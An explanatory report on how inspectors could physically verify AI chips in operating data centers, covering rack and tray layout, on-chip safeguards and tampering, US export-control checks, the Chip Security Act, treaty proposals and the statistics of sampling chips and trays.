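# Physically inspecting AI chips inside operating data centers

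## What an inspection of AI chips checks, and what stands in the data hall

In a physical inspection of AI chips, people from outside the company that runs a data center visit it while it is operating and check the installed processors against a declaration. These processors are accelerators, chips built for AI computation, such as NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. Proposals for domestic regulation and for treaties include such inspections because training a leading AI model takes thousands of accelerators running for months, and that much hardware is hard to hide and fairly easy to count. A rule might cap the number of accelerators in a country, specify where they may be located, or restrict what they may compute, and checking compliance with any of these eventually requires an inspection in person.

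*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts twenty proposed ways of governing AI through its hardware by how ready each one is. Ansari rates physical inspection as the only one of six verification methods that is fully deployable today, but notes that inspections take a lot of labour and leave the time between visits uncovered. That rating covers very different activities, though. Ansari also cites an auditing scheme by Miles Brundage and colleagues whose highest level includes short-notice visits, destructive testing of hardware samples and continuous monitoring. Brundage and colleagues consider that level not yet feasible. Inspectors can already walk into a hall and count chips, but establishing that nobody has altered them is harder, and how much harder depends on what the hall contains.

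### From chip to cluster

A single AI accelerator contains several parts. In NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra, the GPU used in GB300 systems, one package holds two pieces of silicon (dies) and eight stacks of memory. The package is the closed unit that most people would call the chip. A very fast link joins the dies, so software treats them as a single GPU with 208 billion transistors. Two of these packages and one ordinary processor (a CPU) make up a board, and two boards go into a compute tray, a flat drawer that slides into the rack. The tray also holds network adapters, storage drives and small management controllers. Liquid runs through metal cold plates on top of the GPUs and CPUs.

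A rack holds 18 compute trays, which contain 72 accelerators in total, and nine switch trays. NVIDIA's *Hardware*, which documents the earlier GB200 rack, lists a power draw of about 120 kilowatts, and its *System Hardware & Components* lists up to 142 kilowatts for the GB300 rack. Each accelerator can exchange data with others in its rack roughly nine times as fast as with accelerators elsewhere, and all 72 can work as a single unit. Engineers call such a rack a rack-scale system. A cluster is a set of racks joined by a network. The largest configuration in NVIDIA's *Appendix B*, a reference table for builders, has eight racks, with 144 compute trays and 576 accelerators.

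Real sites are far bigger. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, second in the world, with about 946 megawatts of available computing power capacity. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), which draws on the owner's stock-market filing, lists about 110,000 GB200 processors in a first cluster, 110,000 GB300 processors in a second, and at least 220,000 more GB300 processors in an expansion that Epoch AI judges to have been complete since June 2026, for a total of at least 440,000.

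There is an ambiguity in the figure, since "GB200" properly names the board with two GPUs on it, and the filing might be counting boards. The power figures settle the point. The first cluster draws about 210 megawatts, or 1.9 kilowatts per processor, and one accelerator's share of a 120-kilowatt rack is 1.7 kilowatts, where a board's share would be 3.3. So the filing counts accelerators. If all of them stand in the standard 72-accelerator rack, the site breaks down like this:

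| Level | Accelerators in each | Number at Colossus 2 (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Package (one accelerator) | 1 | 440,000 |
| Board | 2 | 220,000 |
| Compute tray | 4 | 110,000 |
| Rack | 72 | about 6,100 |

This layout looks likely to last for a while. The successor rack, Vera Rubin NVL72, keeps the pattern of 18 trays with four accelerators each, according to *Supermicro начала поставки NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 с CDU на 1,8 МВт* (ServerNews, 2026). It was already running at four cloud companies in July 2026, according to *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* (Mitchell, 2026).

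The tray is the important unit for an inspector, because nobody can reach one accelerator without pulling out a tray that holds four. The other 68 in the rack may be working on the same job, as may thousands in other racks. In synchronous training, all chips must finish each step before any can start the next, so one missing chip can halt all of them. The loss from a halt depends on the job, how its owners have prepared for failures, and how the site divides its hardware. Epoch AI cautions that a data center may run many workloads side by side or split its capacity among several users.

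### On-chip safeguards and the owner's advantage

Counting chips would be enough to check rules about their number, but many proposals also rely on on-chip safeguards, which are functions built into an accelerator or its board that enforce a rule or produce evidence of compliance. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, gives three examples. With location verification, a chip answers signals from servers at known locations, and the delay in its reply sets an upper limit on its distance from them. A bandwidth limit stops more than a set number of chips from exchanging data at high speed, so they cannot train a large model together. With offline licensing, a chip slows down or shuts off after performing the amount of computation its license allows. In April 2026, Ansari rated software-based location checks a near-term prospect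 but said on-chip metering of computation still needed research.

All of these safeguards are hard to secure because the party they constrain has the chip. An owner can try to tamper with it in private for as long as it likes, with whatever laboratory it can afford. Tampering here means altering a chip, its board or its firmware (the low-level code that runs the device) so that a safeguard no longer works as declared. CNAS concedes that commercial safeguards do not typically aim to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) observed that NVIDIA did not claim its confidential computing, which isolates and encrypts work on the chip, was secure against sophisticated physical tampering. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) reaches much the same judgement about confidential computing in general.

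One response is to build better enclosures. Makers of cryptographic equipment have for decades sold processors in enclosures that sense a breach and wipe their secrets. As of April 2025, Petrie and Aarne knew of no public break of the four products then holding the top US certification, although someone had broken an older IBM device. They still thought that hardware security favours the attacker more than cryptography does. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the same design, left open whether states could defeat the best enclosures, and at what cost per device. It also suggested adding randomized inspections to enclosures that disable the chip.

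Inspection helps because detecting tampering is less demanding than preventing it. Petrie and Aarne argue that verifying how a party has used its chips only requires tamper-evident enclosures, so that nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. If the party has made a promise about future use and might break it openly, the enclosure must make the chip useless when someone tampers with it. Ansari reaches a similar standard by considering who might cheat and how. A company trying to avoid license costs will mostly attack firmware and software. A state with a semiconductor laboratory can open a chip and edit its circuits, but Ansari considers it economically implausible to do this to thousands of chips one at a time. A violation that matters requires many chips, and each altered chip gives inspectors another chance to find something. Ansari compares this approach to that of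 the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors count on cheating to leave traces.

This seems right for alterations that someone must make by hand, but it is weaker elsewhere. A flaw in the safeguard's software may be exploitable on every accelerator at once without changing how the board looks, so inspections cannot make up for a badly designed safeguard. Inspections also reveal tampering only after it has happened. Petrie and colleagues consider tamper evidence useful only where inspectors can reach the GPUs and misuse does not need to be stopped immediately, and a training run of a few months could begin and end between two annual visits. The economic argument also depends on a cost per chip that they say is unclear.

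### Three questions, three depths of inspection

An inspector may want to know whether the declared chip is there, whether anyone has altered it, or whether the factory built it as designed. These questions require different work, though people group them all under "verification".

In an identity check, the inspector confirms a chip's presence and serial number without opening the tray. The operator has to supply an inventory and an escort but can keep the machines running. The check shows only that the chip was there that day. CNAS recounts a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, bought 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. One proposed remedy is to train cameras on the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes their main purpose as making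 sure that nobody removes, adds or modifies chips to get around the rules.

An opened-tray examination checks whether anyone has altered the chip. Inspectors pull the tray and study the boards and packages without destroying them. The operator has to take at least four accelerators out of service, disconnect them from power, coolant and the rest of the rack, and accept the risk that they may not work properly afterward. The examination can extend beyond the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne consider placing safeguards in the network adapter or the management module as well as on the GPU, and note that the protective boundary could enclose a single chip, a board, several accelerators in a tray or an entire rack. An inspector needs to know which of these the rule relies on before deciding what to open.

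Destructive examination can help determine whether the factory built the chip as designed. A laboratory takes the package apart layer by layer, so the operator permanently loses the accelerator. The basic techniques are already in commercial use. *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025), by TechInsights, a firm that studies other companies' chips, describes the two dies, the memory stacks and the connections between them in a Blackwell GPU taken from a server. Such a description does not prove that the chip's circuits contain nothing extra. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists as an open research problem how to check whether a scanned hardware layout matches the code in which engineers specified the design.

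The questions do not match the depths of inspection perfectly. If someone has altered a chip inside its package, only a laboratory will find the change, because an inspector with an open tray sees only the outside. Ansari regards a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture as the more serious threat from states, because it spreads through an entire production run. If every chip in the run carries the flaw, a laboratory needs to examine only one, provided it can recognize the flaw. It needs to examine many more if an owner has altered only one chip in a hundred, because most of the chips an inspector picks will be unaltered.

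### Who has a stake in the visit

Six parties have a stake in an inspection. The inspecting body may be a national regulator, a foreign government's team or an international agency. The operator runs the computers and may rent the building from an owner who controls the doors, power and cooling. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* provides for this arrangement, with the customer's hardware housed in a commercial data center. Tenants are customers whose work runs on the operator's chips. The chip vendor designed the hardware, and the host government has authority over the site. One company can fill several of these roles. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as both the owner of the chips at Colossus 2 and one of their users, along with Anthropic and Cursor.

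The inspecting body, the operator, the tenant and the building owner have different interests even when nobody is cheating. The inspecting body would like to arrive at short notice, choose the trays itself and watch their removal. The operator earns money from running machines, so it would rather hand over trays that are idle or already due for repair. The tenant pays for computing time and keeps its model and data on the hardware, so it stands to lose from an interruption or a leak even if it is not under suspicion. At a shared site, it may also worry about what a competitor learns. The building owner can admit inspectors but has no right to open somebody else's rack.

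Operators have their own reason to want the examination, because a foreign backdoor would hurt them first. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for organizations to physically inspect critical hardware as part of their own defences, before first use and periodically afterwards, using X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. An operator that already does this has less to fear from an outside inspector with the same equipment, although it will care a great deal about who the inspector is.

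Under domestic regulation the host government sends the inspectors, whereas under a treaty it receives inspectors who may come from a rival country, and it may itself be suspected of violating the treaty. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) class data center inspections among the methods that work only if the inspected country grants access, and they expect objections over privacy and sovereignty. Baker and colleagues add that verification without adequate restraint could expose sensitive information and concentrate power.

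The vendor knows best what a genuine board looks like, so inspectors will probably need its drawings to recognize an altered one, but it has strong commercial reasons to keep them secret. When inspectors check whether the factory built the chip as designed, they are also examining the vendor and its suppliers, and a country that imports its chips may not accept the vendor's drawings as the standard of comparison.

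## Who may inspect AI data centers now, and what has been proposed

The closest thing to a legal right to inspect AI chips today comes from United States export controls, which determine what goods may leave the country and who may receive them. Because Nvidia and AMD design their chips in the United States, these controls still apply to the chips abroad, including to later resales and some changes of use. They don't apply to chips in American data centers that were never exported. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the controls, can ask to see a few hundred accelerators in Malaysia, but export law gives it no comparable routine power over the 440,000 at Colossus 2, an American data center.

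### End-use checks and the Megaspeed case

BIS's main tool abroad is the end-use check, a visit to confirm that a buyer is real and that the goods are where they should be. Officials make some of these visits before granting a license and others after a shipment arrives. Export control officers stationed at embassies do much of the checking, and agents based in the United States travel abroad to do more. In 2024 BIS had only about a dozen of these officers worldwide, and one of them covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. The bureau completes more than a thousand checks a year, but these cover every kind of controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts.

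American officials have no power to enter a building in another country. The company has to agree and, in practice, so does its government. In China, the commerce ministry arranges the visits. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gets its leverage from trade. Under a policy it adopted in October 2022, if a government delays a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes American goods harder to buy. After another 60 days, it can move the company to the Entity List, which may cut off supply almost entirely. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a rule from November 2026, extends the pressure to whole countries. Those that tolerate evasion of the rule may face import restrictions or new license requirements for advanced chips.

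Such threats may persuade an operator to admit an officer, but they create no right to halt a computing job or pull out a tray. Once inside, the officer can at most check the equipment's identity by looking at it, reading serial numbers, asking questions and comparing the answers with the paperwork, and only to the extent that the operator cooperates.

The best-known recent example involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company. It has acquired more than 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since 2023, in hardware worth $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026). A joint statement from the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) describes the investigation. Commerce opened it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean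 law enforcement officials made an in-person end-use check and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has not been charged, according to YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026).

The joint statement doesn't include a chip count or a finding on whether any chips were missing. It describes the check as taking place "at Megaspeed" without naming a data center, so the officials may have seen an office, a data hall, or both. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had found no evidence of diversion at Megaspeed. Nvidia can match serial numbers to its own sales records better than anyone else, but it was also vouching for a large customer.

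Megaspeed has since hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). This is weak evidence that officials did not count them all in June 2025, since a full count then would have made a new one less necessary. But a company under criminal investigation has other reasons to commission a new count.

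A full count in June 2025 would still have missed any hardware that arrived later. Megaspeed imported $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after Nvidia cut it off, according to Bloomberg findings reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. That would be more than 20,000 GPUs at about $35,000 each, the average price implied by the company's total purchases, or fewer if they were newer, more expensive models.

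Reports in November 2026 also traced a GB300 rack to a data center in China, where BIS would ordinarily refuse to license the export of so powerful a chip. An end-use check starts from the address that the buyer declared. If a rack never reaches that address, or leaves after the visit, an inspector there can at most discover that it is missing. Finding it requires another source, such as customs records, an informant or a signal from the hardware. The case is therefore little evidence of how well anyone can examine a chip, but it suggests that checks after sale are too infrequent, or begin in the wrong place, to keep track of even a whole rack.

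### Agreeing to visits in advance

Governments can secure consent to inspections by making it a condition of sale. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security expanded its validated end-user program to cover data centers. Under the program, the US government vets a foreign company once, and suppliers can then ship to it without a separate license for each order. In return, the company agrees to on-site reviews by American officials. This is a stronger basis for inspection than an ordinary end-use check, because the operator consents before it is under suspicion and would lose a valuable privilege if it later refused. The reviews check whether the company is meeting the conditions of its authorization. Those conditions could in principle include opening trays, but the program was designed around the security of the site and the identity of its customers.

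It is uncertain whether the 2024 program survives. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 divided data center authorizations into universal ones, for companies from the United States and certain allies, and national ones, for companies building in specified countries. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, describes the rescission as covering "most of" the Diffusion Rule, including several license exceptions. The rescission probably ends the universal and national categories, but it does not automatically end the 2024 program, which came from an earlier and separate rule. However, the November rule also amends the part of the regulations that contains the 2024 program, so an operator relying on the program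 would want confirmation from BIS.

### A laboratory test before export

One American rule requires an independent laboratory to handle AI chips, but only before they leave the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on January 15, 2026 and made it easier to sell chips to China up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. BIS used to presume it would refuse licenses for these sales. It now considers applications case by case if the exporter meets certain conditions, including having an independent laboratory review every shipment.

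The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. It may not own a stake in any party to the deal or gain anything from the export beyond its testing fee. It can test a representative sample from each batch instead of every chip. The laboratory chooses the sample, so the exporter cannot steer it towards particular chips. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time.

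The laboratory confirms that four measures of a chip's performance do not exceed what the exporter declared: total processing performance (TPP), which is the rate of arithmetic multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers processed; the speed of the chip's connection to its memory; the speed of its connections to other hardware; and the amount of memory inside the package. These figures determine whether the sale is eligible for the easier review. The tests do not show whether an on-chip safeguard works, and because they take place before delivery, they cannot detect later alterations to the chip.

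Pre-export testing could still help later inspectors, who will need to know what a genuine board looks like. A laboratory that is already testing a random sample could photograph and X-ray it at little extra cost. The January rule requires only a certificate about capabilities, so BIS would have to add a requirement for the images.

After delivery, the rule relies mainly on paperwork. The exporter describes the buyer's physical security and customer screening procedures, and lists any planned remote users from eight countries, including China and Russia. BIS promises to check relevant parts of these certifications routinely, "using any methods it deems appropriate". That wording could cover site visits, and BIS expects only about 100 additional license applications a year, few enough that officials could follow up on many in person. But the chips would be in China or Macau, where an American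 agency can inspect only with permission.

### The November 2026 rule and Nvidia's monitoring tool

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could often rent them in a third country. BIS took the view in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule, which took effect on November 19, limits this. Anyone exporting or transferring advanced AI chips now needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

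"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, either at one data center or across several that work as a unit. Nvidia rates a GB300 accelerator at about 15 petaflops for 4-bit arithmetic, or roughly 60,000 TPP, so about 200 of them, filling fewer than three racks, reach the threshold. Taking on a new tenant can also make an operator subject to the rule long after it installed its chips. Operators that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license.

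The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

All this creates a great deal of compliance work but apparently little inspection. The rule's summary calls for "robust due diligence" by data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories, which must find out who their customers are and who owns them. Neither the summary nor the accompanying press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), mentions a duty to admit inspectors or commission an audit. BIS can attach conditions to individual licenses, so it could still demand access from particular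 operators.

Physical inspection would have a limited role here even with full access, because a rack that serves a Chinese tenant looks the same as one that serves a Malaysian tenant. Inspectors would learn more from contracts, payments and network records than from the boards. They could still count the accelerators and check whether the numbers the operator reports for each tenant add up to that total. If the operator reported 150 accelerators for a restricted customer and the relevant racks held 400, inspectors would have reason to ask about the difference.

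Nvidia now requires cloud providers outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence, its tool for monitoring installed GPUs. Such software can report every day, while an inspector may come once a year or never. But the reports come from machines the operator controls, so someone has to verify that the hardware and firmware producing them are genuine. A chip that stops reporting may have broken, lost its connection or left the building, and it may take a visit to find out which. Fleet Intelligence would be most useful to inspectors as a guide to where to look. Nvidia would have to share the data with them, however, and a foreign government may not want an American company choosing what to share.

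### The Chip Security Act

A bill in Congress would make some form of checking after export mandatory. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), in a draft dated July 15, 2025, gives the Secretary of Commerce one year from enactment to require "chip security mechanisms" for AI chips sent abroad. Despite the name, a mechanism need not be anything built into the chip. The draft lists these possibilities:

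- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the destination that the license approved;
- periodic certifications by an American-headquartered company that all its chips are accounted for, if the Secretary finds that it keeps continuous and secure control of them;
- location verification through a trusted server;
- other methods that the Secretary finds can establish location with significant confidence.

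On-site visits are therefore one of several acceptable methods, and perhaps not the one most exporters would choose. Checking location by software costs little per chip once the software works, and a large American cloud company would presumably prefer to certify its own chips. Audits seem most likely when the other methods are unavailable, such as for older chips that cannot run the software or foreign operators that cannot certify themselves. The draft leaves open who would do the audits, how often, and whether the auditor must be independent of the seller.

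The wording also indicates that an auditor could simply match serial numbers to a list, since an inventory is sufficient and the mechanisms have to verify location. Tampering comes up mainly as something to report. A license holder must promptly inform BIS if it obtains credible information that someone has tampered with a chip or tried to, but nobody has to open a tray to check, so an exporter that never checks may never have anything to report.

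Two other provisions could matter more for inspection in the long run. One allows the Secretary to verify the ownership and location of exported chips "in a manner the Secretary determines appropriate" and to keep a record of where each chip is and who is using it. Inspectors could check chips against this record instead of assembling a list from the seller's and buyer's papers, as they must now. The other provision calls for a study of ways to prevent tampering, including an estimate of the cost of tampering with chips on a large scale. Petrie and colleagues called the cost per chip unclear, and much of the case for inspecting only a sample depends on that cost.

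The draft does not direct the Secretary to require more intrusive measures such as a kill switch, a geofence (a function that disables a chip outside a permitted area) or location hardware on the chip. If location checks run in software on ordinary chips, they will be easier to introduce but probably also easier to defeat, so physical visits will have to catch more of the evasion that the checks miss.

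The House Foreign Affairs Committee has since approved a version of the bill with significant bipartisan support. By July 15, 2026, the Senate's version of the annual defense policy bill was due to include the Chip Security Act in its manager's amendment, a package of changes backed by the defense bill's sponsors, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). The Senate had not yet passed the defense bill, and Democrats had voted the day before against opening debate on it, for reasons unrelated to chips. Much of the technology industry opposed the Chip Security Act, and the administration had not publicly taken a position.

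### What treaty proposals ask for

A treaty could give each country a right to enter the other's data centers, which export controls cannot do. New START, the 2010 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year. No equivalent exists for AI chips, but several proposals describe what inspectors would have to do, and some require much more than anyone does now.

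Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) has the most direct bearing on tampering. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, checking an AI agreement could be about as hard as checking past nuclear agreements, which states managed to do. The preparation must include developing secure, affordable ways to verify that hardware complies, once inspectors have access to it, without exposing secrets. The plan relies on examining a random sample of chips. Inspectors would need to open the trays at least, and to do laboratory work if a chip could have been altered inside its package.

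Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) consider two violations, unauthorized data centers and unauthorized training runs. An inspector can check for the first by finding the building and counting the hardware inside. The second is harder to detect because the same chips can do both permitted and forbidden work. Inspectors would have to examine records or rely on reports from the chips, in which case they would also need to know whether anyone had altered the chips. The proposal does not specify how deeply inspectors should examine the hardware.

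*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats physical access as a substitute for technology. Many of the best technical methods do not exist yet, but on-site inspectors can often do a similar job more intrusively. For example, a state that cannot rely on a chip's report of its own workload can ask for people and cameras in the data hall. Using inspectors this way makes an early agreement more feasible technically but less attractive politically, because the first countries to sign would have to accept the most intrusive visits. Those visits might consist mostly of watching and counting, with less need to take chips apart.

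Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose dividing verification among six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as through whistleblower programs. Built-in features require the deepest inspection because they can be trusted only if the chip itself can. A separate device could come from a source that both sides trust, so inspectors could concentrate on the device and its connections. They would still have to confirm that no data bypasses it, which may mean opening trays but should not require taking the accelerator apart. Whistleblower programs require no access to the hardware.

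The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) compares several possible agreements by how well states could verify them. This seems the right way to decide how thorough inspections should be, because inspectors might only need to check chip identities and search for undeclared sites to verify a limit on the number of chips, but may also need to open server trays if the agreement limits what the chips compute.

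Almost all existing checks are of the shallower kind. End-use checks and the audits in the Chip Security Act concern where chips are, and the January 2026 test concerns how fast they were before they were shipped. None requires anyone to verify that a chip in a working data center is unaltered. Baker's 2023 report suggests a gradual way to reach deeper inspection, which is to build an incomplete verification system early, with legal authorities and precedents that states could extend quickly if they later wanted more. An agreement under the validated end-user program could be such a precedent. BIS already has a reason to visit operators in the program and a privilege to offer them in return, and it could ask them to open a few trays at each review.

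## Choosing which chips to inspect and how many

Inspectors have to pick chips at random from a list the operator has already committed to, and reach them before anyone can swap them. Otherwise, an operator that has tampered with some of its chips could show inspectors only unaltered ones. When both conditions are met, a small sample can be enough to detect tampering. If an operator has tampered with 1% of the 100,000 accelerators at a site, examining 230 of them gives a 90% chance of finding at least one altered chip, provided inspectors recognize every altered chip they examine.

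### From the register to the tray

The procedure starts with a register of each chip's serial number, owner and location. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early design for verifying rules on AI training, proposes a directory that is updated when owners resell or damage chips. Under the scheme in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the last recorded holder is responsible for a missing chip, which gives buyers and sellers a reason to keep their entries correct.

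Existing records are not enough. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), American export filings show what a company has received over the years, not what is at a site today. Before the visit, the operator would have to supply a current inventory and a map showing the hall, rack, tray and position of each serial number. Without the map, an inspector could hardly find a particular chip among 100,000. The map also commits the operator to a location for each chip, so the operator would have to explain any chip found elsewhere.

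Next, a program draws serial numbers at random, with every chip equally likely to be selected. The operator must not be able to predict the result, but it will also want assurance that the inspectors are not using the draw as a pretext to look at a particular tenant's machines. One simple solution is for each side to hand over a random number in a sealed envelope. They open both envelopes together, and a published program uses the two numbers to pick the chips, so neither side can steer the draw alone.

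The sample should be drawn after the inspectors have arrived and hardware has stopped moving. If 1% of a site's chips are altered, a sample of 230 will contain only two or three altered chips on average. An operator that saw the list a day early could pass the inspection by replacing just those. During the freeze, nobody moves a chip or tray into, out of or around the site until the inspectors have examined the selected chips. The machines can keep computing, but repairs have to wait. Baker's 2023 report on nuclear arms control suggests watching the exits of rooms and buildings and checking whatever leaves. *New START annex inspections* provides a nuclear precedent by tying some procedures to the missiles and bombers present when "pre-inspection restrictions" began.

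A freeze on moving chips does not stop an operator from restoring genuine firmware over the network minutes before the inspection. Shavit raises a similar problem with late firmware updates and suggests that chips may need to report their firmware version to a remote server well before the visit. Without such reports, the freeze has to cover firmware changes too.

Export-control proposals give owners more time to produce the selected chips. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) proposes that officials draw serial numbers every two weeks and ask owners to submit those chips at short notice, perhaps by mail. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a deadline of 24 to 48 hours for sending a chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate. Meeting that deadline would probably show that the chip was already in the country, but the owner would still have time to undo some kinds of tampering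 or put the requested serial number on a clean chip.

At the tray, inspectors first confirm that they have the right chip. A sticker is poor evidence because it can be copied. In a 2026 indictment that Avellar and Grunewald describe, American prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro used non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers to stand in for servers already smuggled to China. A stronger check is to authenticate the chip while it is powered on, using a cryptographic key stored inside it.

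Some selected chips will be unavailable, perhaps for a good reason, such as a repair. Inspectors should still count each one as a failure until they have examined it. If they accepted substitutes instead, an operator could make excuses for the two or three chips that would reveal a violation. Baker also suggests requiring sites to keep each chip for a minimum period before shipping it out, so that they cannot keep claiming that the requested chips have just left.

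If inspectors draw their sample only from the register, they will never select a chip that the operator left off it. They also need to count the chips in the hall, pick some positions at random and check that the serial numbers there appear on the register.

### Calculating the sample

Let f be the share of chips that the operator has tampered with, and d the chance that inspectors recognize a tampered chip when they examine it. One randomly drawn chip exposes the tampering with probability df and fails to expose it with probability 1 − df. If the draws are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − df)ⁿ. Inspectors who want a probability p of at least one discovery need

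(1 − df)ⁿ ≤ 1 − p.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − df), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the smallest sufficient sample:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − df), rounded up.

Shavit gives a more elaborate version for catching forbidden training runs. It replaces f with the smallest number of chips that could finish the run in the time available, divided by the total number the owner has. It replaces d with the chance that a chip has saved a snapshot of the run for inspectors to find. Baker simplifies this to F × ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N), where M is the number of chips a serious violation requires, N is the number in the pool, and F is the number of inspection rounds per year.

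Neither Baker's version nor the one CNAS uses for smuggling has a term for mistakes in the examination. That omission is reasonable for smuggling, since an owner who no longer has a chip cannot easily produce it. But inspectors may examine a tampered chip and miss the tampering. Plant health inspectors face the same problem with pests that are hard to see, and the International Plant Protection Convention's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008) advises them not to assume that they will recognize every infested item.

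For a site with 100,000 chips and a 90% chance of detection, the formula gives these samples:

| Tampered chips | Share (f) | Sample if d = 1 | Sample if d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5% | 45 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 230 | 460 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 2,302 | 4,605 |

Halving d roughly doubles the required sample. The value of 0.5 is illustrative, and the real value depends on the alteration and the inspectors' equipment. The formula also assumes that each examination of an altered chip is an independent chance to detect the alteration. If an operator has altered all the chips in the same way and the equipment cannot detect that alteration, inspectors will miss it however many chips they examine. If they think there is a 50% chance that their method works at all, they cannot put their chance of detection above 50%. This case seems more realistic for a capable state, which could test its alteration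 against known inspection methods before using it.

The target chance of detection, p, matters less than the choice of f, the fraction of chips assumed to be altered. If 1% of chips are altered and inspection always catches an altered chip (d = 1), a 50% chance of detection takes 69 chips and a 99% chance takes 459. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets its target by how dangerous the material is. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a Los Alamos National Laboratory training guide, gives 90% for plutonium and highly enriched uranium and 50% for low-enriched uranium.

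Finding no altered chips in a sample does not prove that a site has none. If the operator had altered 0.1% of its chips, a sample of 230 would include an altered chip only about one time in five.

Inspectors can spread the sample over a year. Four visits with 58 chips each give the same overall chance of detection as one visit with 232, as long as the altered chips stay altered and in place. The first visit alone has a 44% chance of finding an altered chip. An operator might tamper with fewer chips and run them for longer, but each chip would then go through more rounds of sampling. Shavit calculates that this tactic reduces the chance of detection by less than 5%, even for a run that takes 100 times as long.

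### The effect of trays

Inspectors have to pull out a tray of four chips to reach any one of them, so it makes sense to select whole trays. The site with 100,000 chips has 25,000 trays. If the operator has packed 1,000 tampered chips into 250 trays, 1% of the trays contain tampered chips, and inspectors must draw about 230 trays, holding 920 chips, for a 90% chance of detection. If the operator has instead put one tampered chip in each of 1,000 trays, 4% of the trays contain a tampered chip, and about 57 trays are enough for the same chance. Those trays hold 228 chips, almost the same number as inspectors would need if they sampled chips individually.

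An operator that understands this will tamper with whole trays. It would probably do so anyway, because a forbidden job would run on whole trays or racks. Inspectors should therefore plan to inspect 230 trays. If they are short of time, they can examine one randomly chosen chip in each tray and still have a 90% chance of detection, assuming d = 1, whether the tampered chips fill whole trays or are spread out. Examining all four chips in each tray raises the chance to nearly 100% if the operator has spread them out.

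With d = 0.5, the spread-out arrangement requires inspecting 114 trays. The packed arrangement requires 245 if inspectors have an independent 50% chance of recognizing each of the four tampered chips, because they then miss all four only one time in sixteen. It requires 460 if whatever hides the tampering on one chip also hides it on the other three.

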